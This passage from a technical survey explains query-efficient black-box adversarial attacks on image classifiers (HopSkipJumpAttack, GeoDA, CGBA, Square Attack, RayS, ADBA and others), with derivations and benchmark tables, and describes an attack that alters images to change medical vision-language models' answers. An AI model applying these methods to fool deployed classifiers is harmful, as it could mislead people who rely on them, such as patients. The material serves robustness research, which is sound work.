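The main experiment used 50 pairs of ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-18 network. Each targeted attack started from one picture in the pair and had to come close to the other while keeping the first picture's label. The table gives the share of pairs for which the mean squared error fell below a threshold. An error of 0.001 corresponds to an average change of about 8 brightness levels per value, and 0.0001 to about 2.5.

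| Queries | Error limit | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.001 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 0.001 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| 20,000 | 0.0001 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |

At the stricter limit, HopSkipJumpAttack did about as well with 20,000 queries as QEBA-S and QEBA-F did with 10,000. The subspace therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor closer to two than to the four that the cosines suggest. Part of the difference may come from the binary searches, since the subspace does not reduce the number of queries they need.

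With only 50 pairs, the differences between the three subspaces are mostly too small to interpret. QEBA-I had no clear advantage despite using five surrogate models. Li and colleagues suspect that 280,000 images were too few to find the best patterns in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

### What smooth noise gives up

An attacker who estimates the gradient within a subspace misses the part outside it, however many queries they make, but an attack can still succeed with much of the gradient missing. *Prior Convictions* gave a random 20% of the gradient's values their correct signs and gave the rest random signs. A single FGSM step with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the pictures.

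Restricting an attack to a low-frequency subspace usually makes the perturbation larger. Guo and colleagues measured this by running Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack in that subspace. The attack uses exact gradients, so estimation error did not affect the result.

| Frequencies kept in each direction | Dimensions | Mean squared error | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 0.000028 | 100% |
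| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 0.000156 | 56% |

With the lowest eighth of the frequencies, the attack always succeeded, but the squared error was 2.5 times as large, so the perturbation was about 1.6 times as long. With fewer dimensions, the attack could not find an adversarial example for some pictures.

These errors also give a rough estimate of how much of the gradient lies in the low frequencies. If the decision boundary is flat and a subspace contains a fraction r of the gradient's squared norm, the shortest route to the boundary within that subspace is 1/√r times as long as the shortest route overall. A squared error 2.5 times as large therefore implies r ≈ 0.4, in only 1.6% of the dimensions. That is high compared with the 25% that Li and colleagues found in a subspace four times as large. The two tests used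 different networks, and a white-box attack can exploit curves in the boundary, so 0.4 is probably too high. Even so, both figures are well above the subspace's share of the dimensions.

Whether smooth noise helps depends on the model. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) compared an ordinary gradient attack with a version restricted to low frequencies. Where the ordinary attack already succeeded consistently, the restriction only made it less effective. It helped most against defended models, which the paper attributes to gaps in those defences rather than a general advantage of low frequencies. Guo and colleagues report, from the same work, that restricting the attack to high frequencies did not bring the same benefit, so having fewer dimensions cannot be the whole explanation.

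### Searching a generative model's latent space

An autoencoder's latent space, the set of short codes from which its decoder reconstructs pictures, offers patterns learned from photographs instead of fixed waves. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, search this space with labels alone. They encode the original picture x as a code z₀, look for a different code z, and query the model with

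x + G(z) − G(z₀)

where G is the decoder. Querying G(z) directly would give a blurred picture, because the decoder loses fine detail. Subtracting G(z₀) removes most of this error and leaves only the change that the new code makes.

In each step, the attacker adds Gaussian noise to a code on the decision boundary and uses the returned labels to estimate the direction across the boundary. They then run a binary search along a semicircle with z₀ at one end and the boundary code at the other. No code on the semicircle is farther from z₀ than that boundary code.

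Khine and colleagues say that adding the difference between two decoded pictures expands the search from k dimensions to as many as 2k. Their proof gives this upper limit for the differences between any two codes, but the attack keeps z₀ fixed and varies only z, so it still searches k dimensions.

Khine and colleagues tested the attack with 200 images or pairs of images per network. The most relevant comparison is with CGBA, which uses the same semicircular search but draws its noise from low frequencies of the DCT. In targeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average l2 distance after 10,000 queries was 12.8 for the latent attack and 77.9 for CGBA, which is the sixfold reduction they emphasize. The strongest competitor in the same test was HopSkipJumpAttack, whose average distance of 21.6 was 1.7 times that of the latent attack.

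The targeted results also depend on how the attack starts. If the starting picture's code doesn't produce the target label, Khine and colleagues adjust the code by gradient descent on a classification loss. They don't say which classifier supplies the gradients. An attacker who sees only labels couldn't get gradients from the model under attack and would need a surrogate.

Untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, show the limits of a small search space. After 1,000 queries the latent attack was ahead of CGBA, with an average distance of 11.0 against 13.2. They were level after 2,500 queries, but after 10,000 CGBA had reached 1.7 and the latent attack only 3.1. The latent attack's pictures still had slightly higher structural similarity (0.996 against 0.993), a measure of visual resemblance that equals 1 for identical pictures.

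In targeted attacks on the vision transformer, replacing an autoencoder based on VGG16 with one based on ResNet-50 also raised the average distance after 10,000 queries from 6.3 to 10.9. The median rose only from 5.6 to 6.2, so a minority of difficult pictures accounted for most of the change.

### Low-frequency tests of medical models

*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* (2026) uses low-frequency noise to attack models that answer questions about medical images. The attacker tries to change the model's answer to a multiple-choice question by altering only the image. The attack is score-based because the attacker sees the scores the model gives to possible next words. It was tested with questions from the MedXpertQA benchmark on three models: MedGemma 4B and 27B, which are built for medicine, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-Instruct 4B.

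Within fixed limits on the perturbation, the attack changed more than 40% of the previously correct answers. The images included radiology, pathology and electrocardiograms. Attacks that could change colour did consistently better than attacks limited to brightness. The paper attributes this to the brightness attacks having fewer degrees of freedom, since they have to change the colour channels of each pixel together.

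## 2019: HopSkipJumpAttack, gradient estimation at the decision boundary

Unlike masks and subspaces, which change the noise the attacker draws, HopSkipJumpAttack, by Chen and colleagues, changes where the attacker adds it. The attacker moves a misclassified picture onto the decision boundary, adds small random noise to it many times, and estimates a gradient from the labels the model returns. The estimate gives equal weight to noise that restores the original label, which the attacker discards in the Boundary Attack.

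### An even chance of either label

The method relies on a margin S, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the original label. In a targeted attack, S is the target label's score minus the highest other score. S is positive when the attack succeeds, negative when it fails, and zero on the decision boundary. The attacker cannot observe S but can infer its sign, φ, from the predicted label. φ is +1 for a wrong label (or the target label, in a targeted attack) and −1 otherwise.

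At a boundary point x, the gradient of S points straight across the boundary into the wrong-label region. A small step that leans in this direction gives a wrong label, and a small step that leans the other way restores the original one. A random step is equally likely to do either. The attacker draws B random directions u, each of length 1, queries the model at a distance δ along each of them, and computes

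ĝ = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

HopSkipJumpAttack averages random steps from a point at the boundary, keeping the direction of steps that give a wrong label and reversing steps that restore the original label. Every term therefore points at least slightly into the wrong-label region. The components parallel to the boundary cancel on average, because each step has an equally likely counterpart with the same perpendicular component and the opposite parallel one, and both get the same label if the boundary is flat.

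In the two-value picture with slopes 3 and 1, the noise patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) both raise S, so both get +1, and their average is (1, 0). With scores, the same two patterns gave the exact gradient, because the attacker could see that the first raised the loss twice as much as the second. Labels don't show this difference, so the average approaches the right direction only after many random patterns.

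If the boundary curves, a step almost parallel to it may land on the unexpected side. Chen and colleagues prove that the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

where L limits how fast the gradient can change from one place to another. The bias therefore vanishes as δ shrinks. The proof divides the sphere of possible directions into two caps, where the slope settles the label, and a band between them, where the curvature can. In high dimensions most directions lie close to the middle of this band, which is why d appears in the bound.

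HopSkipJumpAttack cancels the d by setting δ to D/d, where D is the distance from the original picture to the attack's picture at the start of the iteration. The bound becomes 1 − 9L²D²/(8‖∇S‖²), which is above zero only if the gradient can change by less than about 0.94 of its own length over the distance D. Early in an attack, when D is large, the theorem may therefore guarantee nothing.

### What one label is worth

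To compare how useful labels and scores are for estimating the gradient, we assume Gaussian noise, a flat boundary and a starting point exactly on it. As before, n scores give an estimate whose squared cosine with the true gradient is about n/d when n is far below d.

A label supplies only the sign of each measured slope. As in Sign-OPT, this multiplies the cosine by √(2/π), or 0.80, so the squared cosine is

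(2/π) · n/d ≈ 0.64 · n/d

For estimating the gradient, one label queried at the decision boundary is about 0.64 times as informative as one score, so 157 labels match 100 scores. By comparison, the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues used 50 labels to replace each score.

The lost precision is therefore a minor part of a decision-based attacker's disadvantage. Unlike a score-based attacker, they also have to find the boundary first and return to it before every new estimate.

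### Why a point off the boundary ruins the estimate

A noise step of length δ typically moves the picture towards or away from the boundary by only δ/√d, or δ/388 on an ImageNet picture. If the picture lies several times that far inside the wrong-label region, almost no step reaches the boundary, so almost every query returns the same label.

The table extends the calculation above, and both are this report's own. It measures the distance to the boundary, c, in units of δ/√d, the typical movement of one noise step. In the plain estimate, one label is equivalent to 4p(c)² of a score, where p(c) is the height of the standard normal curve at c. Subtracting the average answer, m, as explained below, raises this to 4p(c)²/(1 − m²).

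| Distance from the boundary | Steps that restore the original label | Value of a label, plain | Value of a label, average subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.012 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.00008 | 0.015 |

These values hold for large batches of queries. At a distance of 3, all 100 queries in a batch return the same label in 87% of cases, and the attacker then learns nothing about the direction.

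Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *GeoDA*, observed this effect in a single experiment. They took a boundary point found by binary search, which lies slightly on the wrong-label side, and queried 1,000 noisy copies of it at each of several noise sizes. None of the copies regained the original label when the noise was too small, or when it was so large that the model could no longer classify the damaged picture correctly. They recommend a size that splits the labels about evenly.

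A precise binary search lets the attack use small noise steps. After only ten halvings, the picture could still lie D/1,024 past the crossing, where D is the distance to the original. For a typical noise step to get back across the boundary, δ would have to be 0.38D, and the boundary is unlikely to be flat over that distance. HopSkipJumpAttack sets δ to D/d and continues the search until the remaining interval is at most D/d^(3/2). This equals δ/√d, the distance a typical noise step moves toward or away from the boundary. In the worst case the picture lies that far from the boundary, and 16% of the steps still restore the original label. The picture is usually closer, because the line to the original tends to meet the boundary at a shallow angle.

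The attacker also corrects for an uneven split by subtracting the average answer from each answer:

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ ( φ(x + δuᵢ) − φ̄ ) · uᵢ

Suppose 84 of 100 steps give a wrong label and 16 restore the original one. The average φ̄ is 0.68, and subtracting it changes the weights from +1 and −1 to +0.32 and −1.68, so the 16 answers now count as much in total as the 84. Chen and colleagues prove that the subtraction reduces the random error once the average answer differs from 0 by on the order of 1/√B, or about 0.1 for B = 100 queries.

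They tested both choices on a CIFAR-10 network by measuring the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient. The proposed δ, which was ten times D/d in this test, gave a higher average cosine than values 10 or 100 times larger or smaller. Subtracting the average helped most when δ was badly chosen.

Noise this small works only if the target accepts very precise inputs. At D = 40, a δ of D/d changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0000007, or 1/5,700 of a brightness level. Saving the copies as ordinary image files would round the noise away.

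### One iteration

An untargeted attack starts from a blend of the original picture and random noise, with just enough noise for the model to err. A targeted attack starts from any picture of the target class. Each iteration then has three steps:

1. The attacker runs a binary search on the line between the misclassified picture and the original.
2. They query noisy copies of this boundary picture and compute ĝ. The first iteration uses 100 copies, and iteration t uses 100√t.
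3. They move the picture along ĝ by its distance from the original divided by √t. If this restores the original label, they halve the step and try again until the model errs.

The next iteration begins with another binary search, which moves the picture back to the boundary, usually closer to the original.

Even a poor gradient estimate can help bring the picture closer to the original. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance of 1 from the original, and the current picture is on it at a distance of 10. Suppose also that the estimate has a cosine of 0.05 with the true gradient, which takes about 590 labels, and is perpendicular to the line back to the original, as is nearly true of most pairs of directions in such a large space. A step of length 5 along the estimate takes the picture to a distance of 11.2 from the original, but 0.25 deep into the wrong-label region. The binary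 search then moves it back to the boundary, at a distance of 8.9 from the original.

The length of the step moderately affects the final distance, which would be 9.4 with a step of 10 and 9.3 with a step of 2. At the best length, the squares of the directions' cosines with the gradient add up. The direction from the original to the picture had a cosine of 0.1 and the estimate had 0.05, so the new direction has √(0.1² + 0.05²), or 0.112. Each batch of labels therefore adds to what the attacker already knows, as long as the boundary stays flat.

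Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges if the attacker has exact gradients and divides the step by t^q, with q strictly between 1/4 and 1/2. In practice they use q = 1/2, where their bound no longer shrinks. They support this choice with an experiment on CIFAR-10, in which it did better than faster decay, no decay or a constant step. Searching over many step sizes in each iteration eventually converged about as fast but used extra queries at the start.

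For an l-infinity attack, the attacker moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its entry in ĝ. The binary search then clips every value to within a set distance of its original and finds the smallest distance at which the model still misclassifies the input.

### What the binary searches cost

The cost of one iteration on an ImageNet picture, with d = 150,528, follows from the threshold. The arithmetic is the report's own. The l2 attack narrows the interval to a fraction d^(−3/2) of its first length, or about one part in 58 million. The number of halvings is

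log₂(150,528^(3/2)) = 25.8, rounded up to 26

The l-infinity attack uses a threshold of d^(−2), or one part in 22.7 billion, which takes 35 halvings to reach. The number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of d, so a picture with four times as many values would need three or four more for l2 and four more for l-infinity.

The first l2 iteration uses 26 queries for the binary search and 100 for the noise samples, plus a few to set the step size. By iteration 25, the noise samples take 500 queries and the search still takes 26. Not counting the step-size queries, 1,000 queries are enough for five or six iterations, 5,000 for about 16, and 20,000 for about 42. Rahmati and colleagues counted 6, 17 and 42 when they ran the attack.

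| Queries in total | Iterations | Queries used by binary search | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 | 156 | 16% |
| 5,000 | 17 | 442 | 9% |
| 20,000 | 42 | 1,092 | 5% |

Binary search therefore uses only a small share of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries except when the query budget is small, and it can explain only a little of the gap between the predicted and measured reductions in queries from QEBA's subspaces. In Opt, binary search uses most of the queries, because every noise direction needs its own search. Chen and colleagues keep the fine binary search threshold for ordinary models and loosen it to 0.01 for a defence that randomises labels near the boundary.

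### Results against the Boundary Attack and Opt

The main test on large images used a ResNet-50 network and 100 correctly classified ImageNet images, ten from each of ten classes. The table gives the median l2 distance between the adversarial images and their originals.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
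| Untargeted | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| Untargeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Targeted | Opt | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| Targeted | HopSkipJumpAttack | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

For both goals, HopSkipJumpAttack got closer to the original pictures with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. The gap is far too large to be due to the choice of pictures, even with a small sample of one hundred from ten classes. HopSkipJumpAttack also did better than the Boundary Attack on three sets of smaller pictures.

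HopSkipJumpAttack's advantage over the Boundary Attack is mainly speed. On MNIST, its median distance after 1,000 untargeted queries was 2.46, compared with 6.14 for the Boundary Attack. After 20,000 queries the two were almost level, at 1.48 and 1.50. On small images, the Boundary Attack's random walk finds adversarial examples about as close to the originals if it has enough queries.

The gap was wider under the l-infinity norm. On CIFAR-10, untargeted HopSkipJumpAttack with 1,000 queries changed no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels in about 70% of the pictures, and the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match this. On ImageNet, after 20,000 untargeted queries, the largest change to any pixel had a median of 0.007 for HopSkipJumpAttack, 0.030 for the Boundary Attack and 0.248 for Opt. This comparison favours HopSkipJumpAttack because it has a separate l-infinity version, whereas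 Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack only for l2.

The median distance for untargeted attacks on ImageNet fell by a factor of 11.6 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries. On a flat boundary, the squared cosines would add up so that the distance fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of noise queries, or by a factor of about five. The real boundary is therefore not flat, and the attack probably also moves towards parts of it that are closer to the original image than where it started.

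HopSkipJumpAttack works even on models that have no gradient. Chen and colleagues built an MNIST classifier that turns every pixel fully black or white and passes the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees. With the cut-off between black and white at 0.5, the attack reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's median was still 5 after 25,000. With the cut-off at 0.1, which lets a small change turn a black pixel white, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within a distance of 3 after 1,000 queries.

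### GeoDA: starting again from the original

Several later attacks keep the label-weighted estimator but use the estimated gradient differently. GeoDA relies on the observation that the boundary is usually close to flat near a photograph. If it were exactly flat, the shortest path across it from the original picture would follow the gradient at the boundary. The attacker therefore estimates the gradient, returns to the original, and searches for the boundary in that direction, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack adds a step to the current picture.

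In the flat example, GeoDA's new direction has a cosine of only 0.05 with the gradient, so it meets the boundary at a distance of 20, farther than the current picture at 10. Each estimate has to improve on the attacker's best result so far, so the last one matters most. Rahmati and colleagues derive a schedule for this in which the number of noise queries grows by a constant factor with each iteration. With their settings, the factor is 1.41 and the first iteration uses 70 queries. A budget of 20,000 then covers 14 iterations, and the last one gets about 29% of the queries. They also suggest averaging new estimates with old ones, which would recover some of the discarded information.

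GeoDA handles only untargeted attacks. A target class may occupy a narrow region that a straight line from the original image, drawn in an imprecisely estimated direction, can miss.

### CGBA: searching along a semicircle

Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, use both directions, the one from the original to the current boundary picture and the estimated gradient. Together they span a plane. In that plane the attacker draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original to the current picture, and looks for the boundary along the curve. At an angle ψ from the current direction, the curve lies at a distance of

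D · cos ψ

from the original, where D is now the distance to the current picture.

The attacker tries 45 degrees, then 67.5, then 78.75, and so on towards 90, until the model gives the original label again. This must happen eventually, because the curve ends at the original picture. The attacker then runs a binary search between the last angle that gave a wrong label and the first that gave the correct one.

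A semicircle is the right curve for a flat boundary because lines drawn from the two ends of its diameter to any point on the curve meet at a right angle. The line from the original to the crossing therefore meets the boundary at a right angle, so the crossing is the nearest boundary point in the plane. In the flat example this gives 8.9, the best result HopSkipJumpAttack can get, without having to choose a step length. *SurFree*, a 2021 attack, had already used the semicircle, but *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) points out that SurFree picks the plane with random directions instead of an estimated gradient.

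The table compares untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, again by median l2 distance. Rahmati and colleagues used 350 ImageNet images, and Reza and colleagues used 1,000. CGBA-H is a variant for strongly curved boundaries.

| Tested by | Attack | Noise | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahmati and colleagues | HopSkipJumpAttack | All frequencies | 14.56 | 4.01 | 1.85 |
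| Rahmati and colleagues | GeoDA | All frequencies | 11.76 | 3.35 | 1.06 |
| Rahmati and colleagues | GeoDA | Low frequencies | 8.16 | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| Reza and colleagues | HopSkipJumpAttack | All frequencies | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 |
| Reza and colleagues | GeoDA | Low frequencies | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 |
| Reza and colleagues | CGBA | Low frequencies | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 |
| Reza and colleagues | CGBA-H | Low frequencies | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 |

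The two tests gave very similar distances for HopSkipJumpAttack, although after 20,000 queries both were about twice the 0.84 that Chen and colleagues reported. Their results for GeoDA differ. Rahmati and colleagues found it ahead of HopSkipJumpAttack at every query budget, but in the later test HopSkipJumpAttack matched it at 7,500 queries and then overtook it. This is probably because the two groups ran GeoDA differently, since its schedule depends on the total budget. GeoDA's early advantage is the more reliable finding because it appears in both tests.

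The semicircle accounts for only part of CGBA's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack. CGBA also searches 9,408 low-frequency dimensions, compared with all 150,528 for HopSkipJumpAttack, and starts with 30 noise queries per iteration, compared with 100. Reza and colleagues varied the number of dimensions on 100 pictures. With 84,672 dimensions, more than half the full number, CGBA reached 10.49 after 1,000 queries and 1.19 after 10,000. With 9,408, it reached 5.29 and 0.88. HopSkipJumpAttack's results in the larger test were 13.42 and 2.49. Most of the gain seems to come from the small subspace at 1,000 queries and from the semicircle, perhaps with the smaller batches, at 10,000.

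Estimating the gradient is also a good use of queries. When CGBA and SurFree searched subspaces of the same size, with half the frequencies in each direction, CGBA reached 0.96 after 10,000 queries and SurFree reached 1.58.

### Targeted attacks and the choice of start

Reza and colleagues traced the decision boundary in the search plane for five images and five pairs of images. It was nearly flat for untargeted attacks but curved sharply around a narrow region for targeted ones. A targeted search that goes far around the semicircle therefore leaves the target region and finds a poor boundary crossing. CGBA-H tries smaller angles instead. It starts at half the angle between the current direction and the estimated gradient and keeps halving until the model returns the target label. It then runs an ordinary binary search from that point straight towards the original image.

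On ResNet-50, the median distance after 5,000 queries in a targeted attack was 21.83 for CGBA-H, 34.58 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 41.71 for plain CGBA. Plain CGBA overtook HopSkipJumpAttack only at about 10,000 queries. After 20,000, the distances were 4.03 for CGBA-H, 5.38 for CGBA and 7.99 for HopSkipJumpAttack. Reza and colleagues suggest that the boundary looks flatter from the original image once the attacker has found a good point on it.

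A better starting picture helps targeted attacks of this kind, as Chen and colleagues had suspected. With a single random picture of the target class, the attack used about 20 queries to find a first boundary point at a distance of about 85. Trying 50 pictures and keeping the best reduced that distance by more than 30 and took about 110 more queries. That is just over two queries per additional picture, which is too few for a full binary search on each. Presumably one query at the best distance so far is enough to reject most of them.

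A targeted attack can also use the content of the pictures at the start. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) uses the edges in the target-class picture to decide how to alter it towards the original, and reports nearly 70% fewer queries than earlier methods when the query budget is small.

### TtBA: a binary search over the mixture

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TtBA*, mix the same two directions and use binary search to choose the proportions. A weight k controls how much of the estimated gradient goes into the new direction. As k increases from zero, the distance to the boundary usually shrinks and then grows, returning to its starting value at a weight called k_bridge. The attacker finds k_bridge by binary search and sets k to two-thirds of it.

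If the boundary is flat, the two directions with equal boundary distances lie at equal angles on either side of the direction with the shortest distance. The weight is not proportional to the angle, so this neither confirms nor refutes the two-thirds rule. Wang and colleagues present the rule as an observation that gives a nearly optimal direction.

TtBA also addresses the risk that the search gets stuck in a local optimum, where no small change of direction helps but a much better direction exists. According to Liu and colleagues, it detects local optima from the curvature of the boundary. Wang and colleagues report that TtBA outperformed earlier targeted and untargeted attacks on most of the networks they tested, using five data sets from MNIST to ImageNet.

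Liu and colleagues object that all attacks of this family use many queries to estimate the gradient, and they aim for budgets below 100 queries. On an ImageNet picture, HopSkipJumpAttack would exceed that budget before its first step, with 26 queries for the binary search and 100 for the noise.

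## From 2019: Searching over signs and squares, with fewer binary searches

Under an l-infinity limit, the NES attack and HopSkipJumpAttack estimate every entry of a gradient and then keep only its sign. An attacker could skip the estimate and search for good signs directly. Successful l-infinity perturbations usually change nearly every value by the full ε, up or down, so the attacker mainly has to choose the signs. An image with d values has 2^d sign patterns, far too many to try, but the attacker can start with any pattern, change part of it, and keep the change if the model does worse.

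### Flipping blocks of signs

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, do this search by repeated halving. Their score-based attack, SignHunter, starts from a guess, such as a plus for every value, and measures the loss. It flips all the signs and undoes the flip if the loss falls. It then does the same, using one query per flip, with the first half of the values, the second half, each quarter, and so on down to single values.

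If four neighbouring pixels have slopes 3, 2, −1 and −2, giving them all plus signs raises the original image's loss by 2ε. Giving them all minus signs lowers it by 2ε, so the attacker goes back to plus signs. Flipping the first two is worse still, but flipping the last two raises the loss by 8ε, the most possible, on the fourth query. If the same slopes come in the order 3, −2, 2, −1, flipping either half doesn't help, and the attacker reaches the best pattern only on the eighth query, after testing each pixel separately. Flipping signs in blocks saves queries only if neighbouring slopes have the same sign.

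Testing single values from the start would take five queries in either order. On an ImageNet picture, the full SignHunter search can take 524,288 queries, while flipping the values one by one takes 150,529. SignHunter does better in practice because it can stop early. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave FGSM the correct signs for only the largest 30% of gradient entries, and it still fooled networks on about 70% of pictures from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They also prove that a full SignHunter search is at least as effective as FGSM if the loss is close to linear over the distance the attack covers.

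Recovering every sign would take many queries even if the model returned the exact number of wrong signs in each guess. An attacker would still need at least d/log₂(d + 1) queries to be sure of finding every sign, or about 8,750 for an ImageNet picture.

With a limit of 10,000 queries per picture, SignHunter failed 3.8 times less often than the best earlier attacks combined and used 2.5 times fewer queries. These figures are averages over three data sets and two norms, so they don't show how much it improved on large pictures. On an ordinary MNIST network, it needed an average of 12 queries.

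### Random squares

Square Attack, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), drops the fixed order of blocks. In each step, the attacker picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, gives all its pixels the same random sign. They keep the new square if it reduces the gap between the original label's score and the highest other score. Later squares can overlap earlier ones, so the attacker can correct early mistakes.

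Under an l-infinity limit, every value in the perturbation stays at plus or minus ε, except where that would push a pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1. The attack starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide, which convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to. The squares then shrink on a fixed schedule. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves their area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 steps, and four more times after that. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 × 224 picture, their sides shrink from 50 pixels to 3.

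When a perturbation is already at its l2 limit, strengthening it in one place means weakening it elsewhere. The attacker picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one, and uses the freed length to strengthen it in the other, keeping the total length at the limit.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search converges for smooth losses under certain assumptions about the random changes. One assumption doesn't directly hold for squares, so the theorem covers a variant of the attack. The better evidence comes from their experiments, where Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter in untargeted l-infinity attacks on three ImageNet networks. The averages count only successful attacks, and Square Attack had a higher success rate, so its average probably includes harder pictures.

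*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reports recent query counts for Square Attack, its own attack RIBA, and SimBA, which adds or subtracts one randomly chosen pattern at a time. All the attacks are untargeted and use the model's full scores, with an l-infinity limit and at most 10,000 queries. Each cell gives the average number of queries for successful attacks, followed by the median.

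| Network | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 233 / 116 | 147 / 67 | 107 / 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 1,567 / 1,021 | 221 / 31 | 239 / 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1,154 / 690 | 204 / 102 | 311 / 79 |

Square Attack and RIBA succeeded on more than 99% of pictures against every network, while SimBA's success rate was 84.8% on Inception-v3 and 80.4% on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries on Inception-v3, so the stripes and a few large squares were enough for half the pictures. Its median on the transformer was 102, probably because the stripes suit convolutional networks.

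RIBA draws its perturbations from a normal distribution, as NES does. It trains a small network on the target model's past outputs and uses that network's gradient to improve the distribution, so it needs no finite differences. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception-v3, it averaged 2,069 queries, compared with 2,779 for Square Attack. Its clearest overall advantage was on the ResNet-18, the network used to tune its settings.

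An attacker who can see the model's scores can do very well without estimating a gradient from noise. On Inception-v3, Square Attack failed on 0.4% of pictures, while the bandit attack with tiles failed on 4.6% with the same query limit. The gap is large, although the pictures and other test conditions differed.

### Sign patterns with labels only

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) searches the same patterns using only the model's predicted labels. The attack looks for the pattern with the smallest distance to the decision boundary in the l-infinity norm. Moving along a pattern changes every value by the same amount, and the attack succeeds once the amount needed to reach the boundary is no more than ε.

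RayS starts with plus signs everywhere and finds the boundary with a binary search. It then flips the signs in halves of the image, then quarters, and so on, as SignHunter does. For each new pattern, the attacker makes one query at the current best distance. If the model returns the original label, the attacker drops the pattern. If it returns a wrong label, the new direction reaches the boundary at least as soon, and a binary search finds its distance. Sign-OPT also uses a single query to compare a new direction with the old one, but it averages the results of 200 such comparisons before moving, whereas RayS moves after each success.

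RayS rejects most poor candidates with a single query each. Liu and colleagues omit this step and describe RayS as running a binary search for every candidate, which overstates the number of queries it needs.

RayS can also expose defences that only appear to work. Chen and Gu tested several defended models and found that accuracy was up to 28% lower under RayS than under PGD, a sign of gradient masking.

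### Comparing two directions without finding the boundary

An exact distance is of little use early in the search, when the boundary is still much farther away than ε and the next improvement will replace the result. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two candidate directions without locating the boundary along either. The attacker flips one block to get direction A and the neighbouring block to get direction B, then tests both at the same distance. If only one gives a wrong label, the boundary is closer in that direction.

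Suppose the best distance so far is 0.40, A reaches the boundary at 0.33, and B reaches it at 0.27. With RayS, the attacker tests A at 0.40 and gets a wrong label. A binary search to within 0.001 takes nine more queries. The attacker then tests B at 0.33, gets another wrong label and searches again, for a total of 20 queries.

With ADBA, the attacker tests both directions at 0.40, and both give wrong labels. At 0.20, both give the original label. At 0.30, only B gives a wrong label, so the attacker chooses B after six queries. The attacker records B's distance as 0.30, while RayS would have found 0.27.

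The saving depends on what happens at 0.40:

| Labels at the current best distance | Queries with RayS | Queries with ADBA |
|---|---|---|
| Original label for A and B | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong label for B only | 11 | 2 |
| Wrong label for A and B, as above | 20 | 6 |

In the middle case ADBA learns that B is better than A, but its recorded distance stays at 0.40. It saves queries by accepting smaller or less certain improvements. (The example keeps A and B fixed. In a real run, RayS would add B's flip to A's once A had succeeded.)

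The best distance for a comparison is the median of the boundary distances in the range still under consideration. If a share a of directions reach the boundary within the tested distance, two independent directions give different labels with probability

2a(1 − a)

This reaches its maximum of 1/2 at a = 1/2. The attacker then needs an average of two attempts at two queries each, or four queries. ADBA tests the midpoint of the range. A variant, ADBA-md, estimates the median from a curve that Wang and colleagues fitted to measured boundary distances.

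On six ImageNet networks, ADBA used 4.3 to 4.8 queries per comparison and ADBA-md used 3.4 to 3.9. The average can fall below four because a comparison ends after two queries if neither direction improves on the old one. ADBA-md needed up to 18% more comparisons, since each brought a smaller improvement, but used 6% to 20% fewer queries overall.

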